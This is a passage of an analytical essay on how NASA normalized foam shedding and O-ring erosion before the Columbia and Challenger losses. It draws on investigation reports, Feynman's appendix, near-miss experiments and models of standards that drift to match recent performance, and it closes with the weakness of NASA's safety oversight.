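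By 1993 managers were closing foam anomalies partly because the foam loss was "in-family". But Columbia came back from a November 1997 flight with 308 marks, 109 of them more than an inch across, and NASA classed the damage as out of family. Engineers traced part of the problem to a new foaming agent, which NASA had adopted to reduce its use of ozone-depleting chemicals. Over the next nine flights they thinned the foam and drilled more holes in it, but the tanks kept shedding foam. NASA then closed the anomaly because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level".

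The Board pointed out that these changes had only brought foam shedding back to its earlier level. NASA had let its reference point move, as it had with the O-rings, by measuring its success against the flights of the mid-1990s, which had also violated the original requirement.

Vaughan thinks NASA accepted foam damage even earlier. In her chapter of *NASA Cultures*, part of a NASA volume on the history of spaceflight, she writes that designers expected to replace damaged tiles and budgeted for it, so foam damage counted as maintenance from the first flight. She also found no series of memos from worried engineers like the one that preceded Challenger. The Board describes strong concern about foam in the early years, and the strict requirement and the engineers' reaction to the 1981 flight support its account. The two accounts may describe different people, since the engineers who wrote a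 rule against debris may not have been the ones who planned the repairs. If Vaughan is right, NASA's attitude to foam drifted less than the Board's history suggests, because part of the organization never treated foam as a flight hazard.

### October 2002 to January 2003

NASA numbered its shuttle missions with the prefix STS but did not always fly them in order. Columbia's last mission, STS-107, flew after STS-112 and STS-113.

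Thirty-three seconds after STS-112 launched on 7 October 2002, a piece of the left bipod ramp measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off and hit the ring that attached a booster to the tank, leaving a dent three inches deep. The group that analysed launch photographs recommended logging the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier bipod loss it knew about. A programme board chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, decided against it and instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix.

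NASA had to resolve an anomaly before the next launch, but an action only had a due date. The action on the foam loss was due on 5 December, after the scheduled launch of STS-113 on 10 November. NASA then postponed the deadline until after the planned return of STS-107, so two more crews would fly before anyone had to explain the foam loss.

At the Flight Readiness Review for STS-113 on 31 October, the tank project's manager, Jerry Smelser, presented slides giving the rationale for flying. He reported that foam had not caused "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights, that the design and process had not changed, that experienced people had applied the foam, and that the probability of losing foam was the same as before. He concluded that the tank was safe to fly with no added risk.

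The Board found this rationale very weak. The design of the ramp had in fact changed. The workers' experience did not make another foam loss less likely, since equally experienced workers had built the ramp that had just failed. A probability "no higher/no lower" than before meant that foam was as likely to come off as on earlier flights.

NASA's headquarters safety office also presented an estimate that there was a 99 percent chance foam would not come off the same area again. The office used only the 61 flights since the last bipod loss it knew of, which excluded the three earlier losses. It also counted the right-hand ramp, where nobody had ever seen foam come off, and assumed that flights without pictures had lost no foam there. By the Board's count, the chance of a flight without a bipod loss was closer to 90 percent. At that rate, the chance of another loss on the two flights before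 the analysis was due was nearly one in five.

Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety at NASA headquarters, questioned the rationale at the review, and an engineering manager later recalled that the tank project had been "severely wire brushed" for claiming that foam had never been a safety-of-flight issue. After discussion, the participants changed the label to "accepted risk". The new label was more honest, but the flight was no safer, because NASA did not change the tank. NASA also did not update the relevant hazard report, and managers signed the certificate for launch.

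STS-113 launched at night, so no pictures showed whether it shed foam. The readiness papers for STS-107 did not mention the foam loss on STS-112, because programme rules only required discussion of open anomalies and the October decision had classified that loss as an action instead of an anomaly.

### Schedule pressure

The space station was behind schedule and over budget, and NASA was trying to regain the confidence of the White House and Congress. The agency had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the station, on 19 February 2004. To meet that date, as of late summer 2002, NASA had to prepare and launch ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the part of its report on organizational causes, the shuttle's budget had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power over the previous decade.

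NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the Node 2 date. The agency's head received monthly briefings on the shuttle and the station, and typically more than half the slides were about how many spare days were left in the schedule. Managers planned to add a third shift and have people work through the holidays. By December they expected to miss the date by one or two months, but they kept it as the target.

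The schedule was also directly relevant to the foam decision. An open anomaly could have delayed STS-113, which was due to bring home a crew from the station, beyond early December. A delay that long would have kept the crew in orbit past their 180-day limit and caused NASA to miss the Node 2 date.

Senior managers told the Board that there was no undue pressure, but many workers said there was. The Board believed the workers, but its formal finding was only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions. This caution seems right, because managers under the same pressure were willing to stop for a problem they considered dangerous. In the summer of 2002, NASA grounded the whole fleet over technical problems discovered on Discovery, which used up much of the spare time in the schedule. Managers had also been treating foam as a maintenance matter for about a decade before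 anyone chose the Node 2 date. The schedule helps explain why they dropped the anomaly category in October 2002, but not why they already considered foam safe.

### Three requests for pictures

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, foam from the left bipod ramp hit the shuttle's left wing. Photo analysts discovered the strike the next day, but none of their cameras had a clear view of it. One lost track of Columbia, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. The analysts had never seen such a large piece hit an orbiter so late in the ascent, and they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

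Employees asked for pictures through three channels. Bob Page, who chaired the photo group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center. Bob White of United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, called Lambert Austin, who was in charge of integrating the shuttle's systems. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the debris, emailed his engineering managers to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

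On the afternoon of 17 January, before any analysis had started, several managers recorded that they had little concern about the strike and that the engineers could wait until after the holiday weekend. The contractor's engineers had at first classified the strike as out of family. But the foam was soon compared in log entries with the piece lost on STS-112, which made the strike look more familiar. The Board noted that the STS-112 foam had hit a booster, whereas this piece had hit a wing.

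Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend using a program called Crater, which predicted how deep debris would penetrate a tile. Researchers had calibrated it on pieces of up to three cubic inches, but the foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile's full thickness. The engineers discounted this result because the program ignored the tile's tougher lower layer and usually overestimated damage, although that overestimation had only been established for small pieces.

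Their analysis of the carbon panels on the wing's front edge was also shaky. Old tests with ice suggested that debris would break through a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. One of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that the panel would hold because foam was less dense than ice. Some of them were uncomfortable with this, and nobody fully explained the assumptions to the mission's managers. Pictures could have shown them where the foam had hit.

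Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which made the main decisions during the flight. At its meeting on 21 January, she said there was not much anyone could do about damage, and asked to see the rationale for flying after earlier foam losses. After reading it, she emailed Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Both had attended the October review, and neither had questioned the rationale there. The Board concluded that she was mainly worried about the next launch, which NASA would have to delay if the rationale was wrong. But if she doubted that foam was safe for the next flight, she had as much reason to worry about the crew already in orbit.

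On the morning of 22 January, Ham learned that Hale and Austin had contacted the Defense Department. She asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and all of them said no. She did not ask the debris team, whose members wanted the pictures. NASA then cancelled its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. Rocha had emailed his request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers regarded it as something engineers would like, not an operational need.

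Ham also worried that turning Columbia to be photographed would interrupt its science experiments, and managers doubted that the images would be sharp enough. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had tried to find out.

About an hour after the cancellation, Ham asked Austin whether they could say foam was too light to ever cause "safety of flight" damage. Austin replied "NO" that afternoon and listed the wing's carbon panels among the critical areas. NASA's managers therefore had a correct description of the danger while Columbia was still in orbit, but they did not reopen the request that day.

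The engineers were in a similar position to Thiokol's engineers the night before Challenger's launch. They had to show a need for pictures to get them, but the best evidence of that need would have come from the pictures. Ham's belief that nothing could be done about damage was also doubtful, because the Board later described a rescue and repair plan that might have saved the crew.

### What a second case proves

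NASA lost Columbia in much the same way as Challenger, seven years after Vaughan published her theory. The similarity looks like strong confirmation, but the chapter of the Board's report that compares the two accidents can't count as an independent test. According to the introduction to *NASA Cultures*, Vaughan worked on the Board's staff and largely wrote that chapter, so it is her own application of the theory to a new case.

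However, the slides from October 2002, the labels that the two offices used in 1992 and the emails about the pictures do not depend on her interpretation. Readers who reject the theory of normalization of deviance still have to explain why NASA kept flying with a problem that its own requirements prohibited.

A bigger problem is that researchers studied both cases because they ended in disaster. To measure the danger of accepting an anomaly, researchers would have to list every anomaly an organization accepted and count how many later caused serious harm. Challenger and Columbia are two of the harmful cases, but they don't show how many anomalies NASA accepted in total. The total must be large, because Vaughan herself notes that many parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission. Even the bipod ramp lost foam on at least six flights that landed safely. NASA may have accepted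 hundreds of other anomalies for equally poor reasons and been right by luck.

A one in ten chance of shedding a large piece of foam toward a fragile heat shield was still a bad risk to take with a crew aboard, whatever happened on other flights. But this objection does mean that nobody can use these two accidents to predict how often a loosened standard will end in disaster.

A fairer comparison would include the problems for which NASA did stop flying. Vaughan writes that the agency always halted flights to fix clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct to a main engine. The problems it came to accept were ambiguous, and the vehicle seemed to withstand them. That difference might explain a good deal, but two accidents are too few to test it.

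Evidence from other industries might help explain how foam strikes became acceptable. For *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) searched four academic databases for "normalization of deviance" and close variants such as "risk normalization". They found 147 separate papers and kept 33 that concerned safety in high-risk industries, 14 of them in healthcare. They excluded four papers that discussed only the shuttle accidents, so the review draws on more than the NASA cases. The papers often linked normalization of deviance to a dulled sense of risk, production pressure, organizational culture and a lack of bad consequences.

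The review is a useful guide to the literature, but it provides little evidence that the theory is true. Most of the papers were conceptual or relied on existing accident reports and case studies. Sedlar and colleagues count 21 papers that used secondary data and say that seven of "the remaining 13" were case studies, although 21 and 13 add up to 34. One person coded all the texts. The team used no formal tool to assess the papers' quality, arguing that such tools don't suit conceptual work. They describe their own model as preliminary and untested.

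Searching for the phrase "normalization of deviance" introduces another bias, because authors who use it have usually already decided that it fits their case. The search is therefore unlikely to find organizations that accepted anomalies and came to no harm, or that noticed the drift and reversed it. The reviewers also use the term in its wider, popular sense, with examples such as firefighters who skip safety checks and clinicians who disconnect monitors early to save time.

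A study by Robin Dillon and colleagues, which Sedlar and colleagues cite, comes closer to a systematic count. It tracked the anomalies that NASA reported across the shuttle programme and found that the numbers tended to fall in the years before each accident. Dillon's team thinks people had stopped reporting familiar problems, though engineers could also have fixed some of them. To distinguish between such explanations, Sedlar and colleagues recommend experiments in which researchers change one detail of an invented scenario and record what people then accept.

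## Why uneventful results loosen a standard

Managers defended both the O-rings and the foam largely by pointing out that the shuttle kept returning safely. The Presidential Commission counted 24 successful missions in the 57 months before Challenger's last launch. In October 2002 the tank project could cite 112 flights on which foam had supposedly never threatened the crew. Such a record is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems.

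### What 24 safe flights can prove

Suppose that every launch has the same chance, p, of destroying the shuttle, and that one launch does not affect the next. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)^24. To find the highest loss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set that chance at 5 percent and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12

Even if the shuttle had been losing about 12 percent of its flights on average, it would have had a 1 in 20 chance of completing 24 flights safely. Statisticians call that 12 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the loss rate. The record therefore ruled out little besides a very high loss rate.

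The bound is roughly three divided by the number of safe flights, so it falls slowly. NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss to bring it down to 1 percent, and about 300,000 to reach 1 in 100,000.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by NASA's management. At management's rate, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

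The 24 flights could hardly settle this disagreement. The chance of 24 successful flights in a row was 79 percent if the engineers were right and almost 100 percent if the managers were. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely before the first launch should, after the twenty-fourth, still have given the engineers a 44 percent chance of being right.

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had better evidence from a study of nearly 2,900 rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature rockets, because the total included early flights that exposed design errors. With careful inspection and choice of parts, NASA might get below 1 in 100, but he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure.

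NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also argued that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities, and defended this by citing their history of success. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

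Estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied just as widely. Rocketdyne, which built them, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300, their managers said 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100.

Feynman made his own rough estimate from the engines' serious failures, which are much more common than disasters. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. A mission used about 500 seconds, so the chance of a surprise was 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems that engineers had not solved.

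NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 missions, or about 1 in 57. Two losses are too few to establish a precise rate, but the engineers' estimates were far closer to the observed rate than their managers' were.

### What a damaged flight adds

When a shuttle lands safely but with damage that nobody predicted, the safe landing is mildly reassuring, but the designers may not understand the hardware as well as they thought.

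An example with invented numbers, which are not estimates for the shuttle, shows how unequal these two pieces of evidence can be. Suppose a fault destroys 1 flight in 1,000 if engineers understand it and 1 in 20 if they do not. Suppose also that damage beyond what they predicted appears on 5 percent of flights if they understand the fault and on 30 percent if they do not.

By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds of "not understood" by the ratio of its probabilities in the two cases.

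| Observation | Probability if understood | Probability if not understood | Multiplies the odds of "not understood" by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flight returns safely | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Damage goes beyond the prediction | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 |
| Damage stays within the prediction | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

An engineer might start out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that nobody understands the fault. If she hears only that the next flight landed safely, she should lower this to 9.6 percent. If she also hears that it came back with unpredicted damage, she should raise it to about 39 percent. Her estimate of the chance of losing the following flight should then rise from about 1 in 170 to 1 in 50, even though the last one landed safely.

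Each safe landing multiplies the odds by only 0.95, so she would need about 36 of them to cancel that warning if she had no other evidence. The shuttle programme had fewer than that before Challenger was lost.

Good inspection results are much stronger evidence. A flight that lands safely with no more damage than predicted multiplies the odds by about 0.70, so five in a row would roughly cancel the warning. It was therefore reasonable for Thiokol's engineers to take some comfort from flights that came back with clean O-rings.

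Whether a result falls within the prediction depends on who sets the prediction and when. Once NASA had accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches, an O-ring with 0.050 inches missing was within the prediction, so engineers could take reassurance from an inspection that should have raised doubts about the joint. That reassurance was justified only if they had changed the prediction because they now understood the damage.

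Feynman thought NASA officials did not understand the O-ring erosion. The mathematical model of erosion assumed that the loss of rubber depended on heat raised to the power of 0.58, an exponent chosen because it best fit data on a similar material. Some of the data points were twice the value on the curve and others were half, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising. Feynman saw little wrong with building such a model, but he objected to believing its answer.

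Feynman also objected to how officials used the term "safety factor". Erosion had reached a third of an O-ring's radius, and in a test an O-ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge designed to carry a certain load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the design has failed. The remaining two-thirds of the beam is not a safety factor, because the beam was not meant to crack at all.

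A reasonable objection to this argument is that many of the shuttle's parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission. Suppose unpredicted damage occurred on 30 percent of flights with a fault that engineers didn't understand, and on 25 percent of flights with one they did. Such damage would then multiply the odds that they didn't understand the fault by only 1.2, and four safe landings would cancel that increase. A broken prediction should therefore alarm engineers less when their predictions are often wrong. But an organization whose predictions are usually poor then loses one of the few warnings it could get before an accident.

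### The cracked turbine blades

Feynman looked at the main engines to find out whether the boosters were a special case. He found that the rules for certifying the engines had loosened in much the same way, even though he thought their engineering was generally of high quality and they had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight.

The original rule seems to have required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice as long as the engine to be certified. Because technicians replaced parts so often that no engine stayed the same for long, NASA began applying the rule to components instead. Then inspectors found cracks in turbine blades inside the high-pressure fuel pump. The earliest had appeared by 1,375 seconds of equivalent full-power time, and the new rule limited the blades to that same time.

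NASA had replaced the standard of double the time with equal time, and set the limit at 1,375 seconds, a running time at which inspectors had already found a crack. The last clean inspection was at 1,100 seconds, so the crack could have formed at any time between the two, and later tests did produce cracks at 1,150. Two turbines that had run for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them, but defenders of the limit pointed to another that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking. Half of that was 1,900 seconds, so 1,375 looked conservative.

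Finally, NASA changed what counted as a failure. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies civil aircraft engines, treated any crack in a turbine blade as a failure. NASA decided to count a blade as failed only if it had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. NASA now treated cracks as a maintenance problem, as it would later treat foam damage.

Feynman admitted that this might be true. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades without a blade breaking, and a redesigned blade seemed to have stopped the cracking. He objected that people had altered the rules, "often with apparently logical arguments", after engineers could not solve problems fast enough to meet both the schedule and the original rules.

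The shuttle's flight software was an exception. A separate group tested every program as a distrustful customer would. It treated any error as serious and investigated it at length, which had happened only about six times. The group judged programs only by these tests, so a successful flight could not make up for a failed test. Even so, managers had recently suggested cutting the tests as unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history. Feynman warned against cutting them because a small change in one part of a program could cause errors in another.

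### The flights left off the graph

Uneventful flights also provided the evidence that Thiokol's engineers lacked on the night before Challenger's launch. That night, managers compared the temperatures of only the seven flights on which heat had damaged an O-ring in a field joint. The coldest, at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, had the most damaged O-rings, but the warmest, at 75 degrees, had two. On a graph the points formed a rough U, and temperature seemed to make no difference.

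In the introduction to their 1989 reanalysis, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley explain that people left out the undamaged flights because they felt these flights contributed no information about temperature (reprinted in Cherry, *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching handout).

Looking only at damaged flights was a mistake. To find out whether cold causes damage, an engineer has to compare how often cold and warm flights are damaged, and a list of damaged flights gives neither rate. The Presidential Commission counted all 24 flights. O-rings were damaged on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66 degrees or above, and on all four of the flights at 63 degrees or below.

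If temperature had made no difference, all four of the coldest flights would have been among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the temperature cutoff after seeing the data. But the Commission also counted by air temperature and found a similar pattern. According to an extract in the Los Angeles Times (1986), four of the 21 launches at 61 degrees or above showed damage, and so did every colder launch.

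Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used 23 of the earlier launches to fit a curve relating temperature to the chance of O-ring damage, then estimated the chance that a field joint would fail catastrophically. Their estimate was at least 13 percent at 31 degrees, the temperature forecast for the launch, and at least 2 percent at 60 degrees.

The estimate for 31 degrees calls for some caution because no shuttle had launched with joints colder than 53, so the curve extends 22 degrees beyond any data. The statisticians also already knew which joint had failed and why. But anyone could have counted the damaged and undamaged flights without their methods. The count would have given Boisjoly something to say when Marshall asked him to quantify his concern, though it would not have proved that the joint would fail.

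Cherry also wonders what would have happened if the flight at 75 degrees had damaged only one O-ring instead of two. The U in the graph would have looked more like a downward slope, and people might have reached the right conclusion even though they were using the wrong graph. After the accident, the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit used the earlier O-ring record as a worked example of trend analysis for NASA.

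In their reviews, managers treated safe flights as proof that the shuttle could fly again, but they left out the flights without O-ring damage when they looked for the cause of the damage.

### How people react to near misses

The arithmetic shows how people should weigh near misses, events that could have ended in serious harm but did not, partly by luck. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making at Georgetown University, have run experiments on how people actually weigh them.

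In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, while the manager who failed got significantly different ratings. NASA employees and contractors made the same mistake as students. An organization that promotes managers on this basis will reward some of them for being lucky.

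Dillon and Tinsley then gave people a risky decision. In one experiment, both groups saw the same information about failures, but only one group got a final paragraph about near misses. People who knew about the near misses tended to choose the riskier option. Students ran a simulated vehicle from day to day, with estimates of likely wheel damage. They were paid according to how well they did, so they had some reason to take the task seriously.

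Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about near misses felt safer but did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. They had tested whether these people were sensibly treating survival as some evidence that a hazard was less dangerous, and this explanation did not fit the results well. They suspect that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from following rules, though they present this as speculation.

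If they are right, asking managers to estimate the risk of failure is a poor way to detect complacency. A manager could sincerely give the same estimate as last year and still take chances that would have worried him then.

A near miss can make people bolder or more cautious, depending on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used three invented settings: a house in the path of a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig facing a storm. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more likely to take precautions.

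This helps explain why NASA changed the booster's nose cap after the debris strike on Atlantis in 1988 but treated smaller foam strikes as maintenance. People can more easily imagine the disaster that almost happened when they see damage as dramatic as Atlantis's than when they see a pitted tile.

Researchers have also looked for ways to help organizations notice near misses. Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014), in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, argue that organizations too often neglect these events, which are often warnings of a later failure. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, which they later wrote with Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, examines whether a strong safety climate helps people recognize near misses. Madsen says in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*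 that safety improvements usually follow a disaster, and that the "gold standard" would be to find the weakness beforehand.

Most of this evidence comes from individuals making one or two decisions about imaginary projects. Nobody in these experiments had to defend a decision to hostile reviewers, as Mulloy did, or live with it for several years. The experiments show that a near miss can make a person feel safer, which is one step in the process Vaughan described, but they do not reproduce the whole process.

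Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley have also studied real airlines, which collect a great deal of data on near misses. Newswise reports that the industry has learned from many of these events but may be overlooking ones that look harmless. Madsen advises airlines to look especially at events that the industry once considered unacceptable but that now happen so often they seem normal. According to Georgetown University's account, organizations also become complacent because decision-makers, after a run of success, turn existing practices into fixed routines and do less to look for further improvements.

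Tinsley has since argued that bad leadership explains some failures to learn from near misses, but that more basic psychology also contributes. This supports Vaughan's case against the amoral calculator theory, since a safe shuttle landing can make even an honest manager more confident about the next launch.

### A standard that follows performance

A standard can change because people draw the wrong conclusion from a safe result, or because somebody built the change into the rule.

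Robert Hotz, a member of the Presidential Commission, suggested to Mulloy that NASA had loosened its O-ring standard in this way. Hotz said NASA had first expected no erosion, then set a limit, and "as the experience went up, your criteria for, say, flight went up too". Mulloy agreed after confirming that Hotz meant the case where the primary O-ring had not sealed.

A simple formula describes a moving reference point, a standard of comparison that people keep resetting to recent experience. Let S(t) be the standard in period t and x(t) the actual performance. Then

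S(t+1) = S(t) + a(x(t) − S(t))

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap that the standard closes each period. The standard never moves if a is 0, and it equals the previous period's performance if a is 1.

Suppose performance starts at the standard and falls by d every period. After t periods, the gap between the two is (d/a)(1 − (1 − a)^t). The gap grows at first but never exceeds d/a, because the standard ends up falling as fast as performance does. An alarm set to go off when the gap is larger than d/a will therefore never go off, however far performance falls.

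At a hypothetical company, software makes decisions and staff check 94 percent of them, a share that falls by 4 points a year. If the company has a fixed floor of 90 percent, it reaches the floor in year 1 and breaches it in year 2, when the share is 86 percent. If its rule instead forbids a fall of more than 5 points in any one year, the reference point moves, with a equal to 1. The gap is then always 4 points, so the company never breaks the rule, even though by year 10 its staff check only 54 percent of decisions.

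A standard that moved only halfway towards the latest figure each year would help, because the gap could reach almost 8 points and a 5-point alarm would go off in year 2. But if the share fell by 2 points a year, the gap would always stay below 4 points and the alarm would not go off. The fixed floor would catch that decline in year 3. A developer that compares the risks of each new AI model only with those of its previous model is using the fastest-moving kind of standard.

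Companies have reason to set loose alarms, because performance varies from year to year and people stop listening to an alarm that keeps going off for no reason. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, who studied the shuttle's tiles, sets out a way of choosing warning thresholds in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*. With her formula, however, widening the threshold to avoid false alarms also lets a larger steady decline go unnoticed.

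A fixed floor can also be wrong. The software in the example might have improved so much that checking 54 percent of its decisions is enough. But with a fixed floor, somebody has to make that case in year 2, when the company must either restore the checks or openly lower the floor. The yearly rule never requires anyone to make it. Still, a fixed floor is useful only if breaching it stops something. NASA never changed its ban on dangerous debris, yet it flew the shuttle anyway despite the problem with foam.

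### When lower standards cause lower performance

In the example, the share of decisions that staff check falls by the same amount whatever the standard is. In practice, people usually try harder when they are further below their target, so a lower standard also weakens the effort to recover. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows called this "drift to low performance" in *Thinking in Systems* (2008). People judge a system's present state, often as worse than it is, and lower their goal to match. The gap is then smaller, so they do less to correct it, and performance falls again.

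Suppose the formula also includes outside pressure that lowers performance by 4 points a year, and that people recover half of whatever gap they see each year. With a fixed standard, performance falls until the gap is 8 points, when the yearly recovery equals the yearly loss. If the standard also moves halfway towards performance each year, the gap settles at 4 points. People then recover only 2 of the 4 points they lose, so performance and the standard both fall by 2 points a year indefinitely.

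The organization with the moving standard would also look better to an inspector who measured only the gap, since it would be 4 points short of its target and the other would be 8 points short. Meadows advised keeping standards absolute regardless of performance, or letting the best past results raise them.

Neither version of the formula explains where the pressure comes from, but the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered an explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work as happening in a space with three boundaries. The organization goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its people have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and they have an accident if it crosses the third. Managers push away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and workers move away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. Both movements tend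 to carry the organization towards the third.

Managers see the budget every month, and workers know when they are tired, but both groups may get no sign of the accident boundary until they cross it. Each saving has an immediate, visible benefit, while its effect on safety is usually invisible, so an uneventful year gives people little reason to reverse it.

Rasmussen pointed out that in a system with several layers of protection, breaking one layer often has no visible effect because the others hold. How close one group is to an accident may then depend on what other groups have done to their layers. When a primary O-ring leaked in January 1985, the secondary held, and reviewers then found the primary's failure easier to accept.

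Rasmussen's picture is harder to test than the formula. His boundaries have no units, and after any accident an investigator can say the organization had crossed one. It also doesn't predict how fast an organization will move, or whether it will move at all if someone pushes back hard enough. It does fit the record of the main engines and the flight software fairly well. Both were under pressure to save time and money, but the software had a separate group whose whole job was to find errors, and the software's standards had not slipped by 1986.

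## Why safety overseers did not stop the drift

The group that checked the shuttle's flight software could run every program itself and reject any of them. The people who oversaw the boosters and the fuel tank could rarely do anything similar. They listened to the project engineers' conclusions and asked questions about them.

Before Challenger, NASA had safety offices at headquarters and at the field centres, a four-level review before each launch and an outside advisory panel, but none of them stopped the flights with damaged O-rings. An overseer may depend on the people it oversees for information, and so never learn how serious a problem is. It may depend on them for money and staff, which can keep it from investigating or objecting. It may also come to share their view of what is normal, and so know all the facts without being alarmed.

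### How a judgement moves up

Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way serious problems stay hidden from overseers in organizations even though no one conceals them. The term mainly describes how overseers depend on others for information. In Vaughan's account, structural secrecy starts with the engineers who work on a part every day. When the part comes back damaged, they analyse the damage, conclude that it is tolerable and report their analysis to the level above.

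The shuttle had about 60 million parts, so reviewers received far more paperwork than they could read and relied on summaries and spoken briefings. They questioned the engineers aggressively, but they could only challenge what the engineers presented. If they found no fault with the numbers, they approved the analysis and passed it to the next level. By the next flight, the engineers could point out that every level of NASA had accepted the problem.

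Vaughan (2004) notes in *Theorizing disaster* that NASA's engineers put "acceptable risk" on their risk assessments for every part of the shuttle. A reviewer who saw those words on the booster charts could not tell from them whether the boosters were more dangerous than other parts.

In July 1985 Jesse Moore, who chaired the top-level review, heard about the nozzle joint in which both O-rings had eroded. The booster project told him that a leak check at 200 pounds per square inch would minimise or eliminate the erosion, and he let the project close the matter. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in *The Silent Safety Program* that nobody told him about the holes in the putty, or that technicians had already used the higher pressure on four nozzle joints and all four had eroded. The Commission thought he had been misled, though not intentionally.

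Adding levels of review helps little when they all rely on the same charts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four levels independently catches half of the flawed analyses whose flaws can be discovered from the engineers' charts. If every flaw could be discovered that way, only 1 in 16 flawed analyses would get past all four levels. But if the engineers have left out or assumed something undiscoverable in 60 percent of flawed analyses, all four levels will miss those, along with 1 in 16 of the rest, so 62.5 percent will get through. Four more levels of the same kind would only reduce this to about 60 percent. Adding instead one reviewer who could test the hardware himself, and so catch half of all the flaws, would reduce it to about 31 percent.

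The House Committee on Science and Technology, which investigated the Challenger accident after the Presidential Commission did, also concluded that nobody could expect these reviews to stop a flight because of a design flaw that the project had already judged acceptable (quoted in Vaughan).

Missing information is only part of the explanation. After a fuller briefing in August 1985, NASA headquarters officials had most of the facts, but they let flights continue. They had been hearing for 17 months that erosion was tolerable, and they judged the facts much as the booster project did.

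Vaughan argues that structural secrecy also affected the Presidential Commission. It had only three months, so it recruited government investigators, who conducted 160 interviews, briefed the commissioners and recommended witnesses. Fifteen working engineers had taken part in the teleconference on the night before the launch, but the Commission called only the seven who had opposed launching. In Vaughan's view, this selection made the dispute look too much like a contest between good engineers and bad managers. She has a stake in this criticism because her book contradicts the Commission's report, but the choice of witnesses is on record.

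### NASA's safety offices before Challenger

After many hours of testimony, the Presidential Commission was surprised to realise that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and none served on the team that made key decisions during the countdown.

NASA's chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety, with a headquarters staff of 20. One staff member spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

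At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware. Most of Kennedy's safety organizations reported to the managers who had to get shuttles ready for launch. The safety staff at Johnson were further removed from the booster project, but they lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware. NASA's overseers therefore tended to lack either the expertise to understand the boosters or the independence to criticise them freely.

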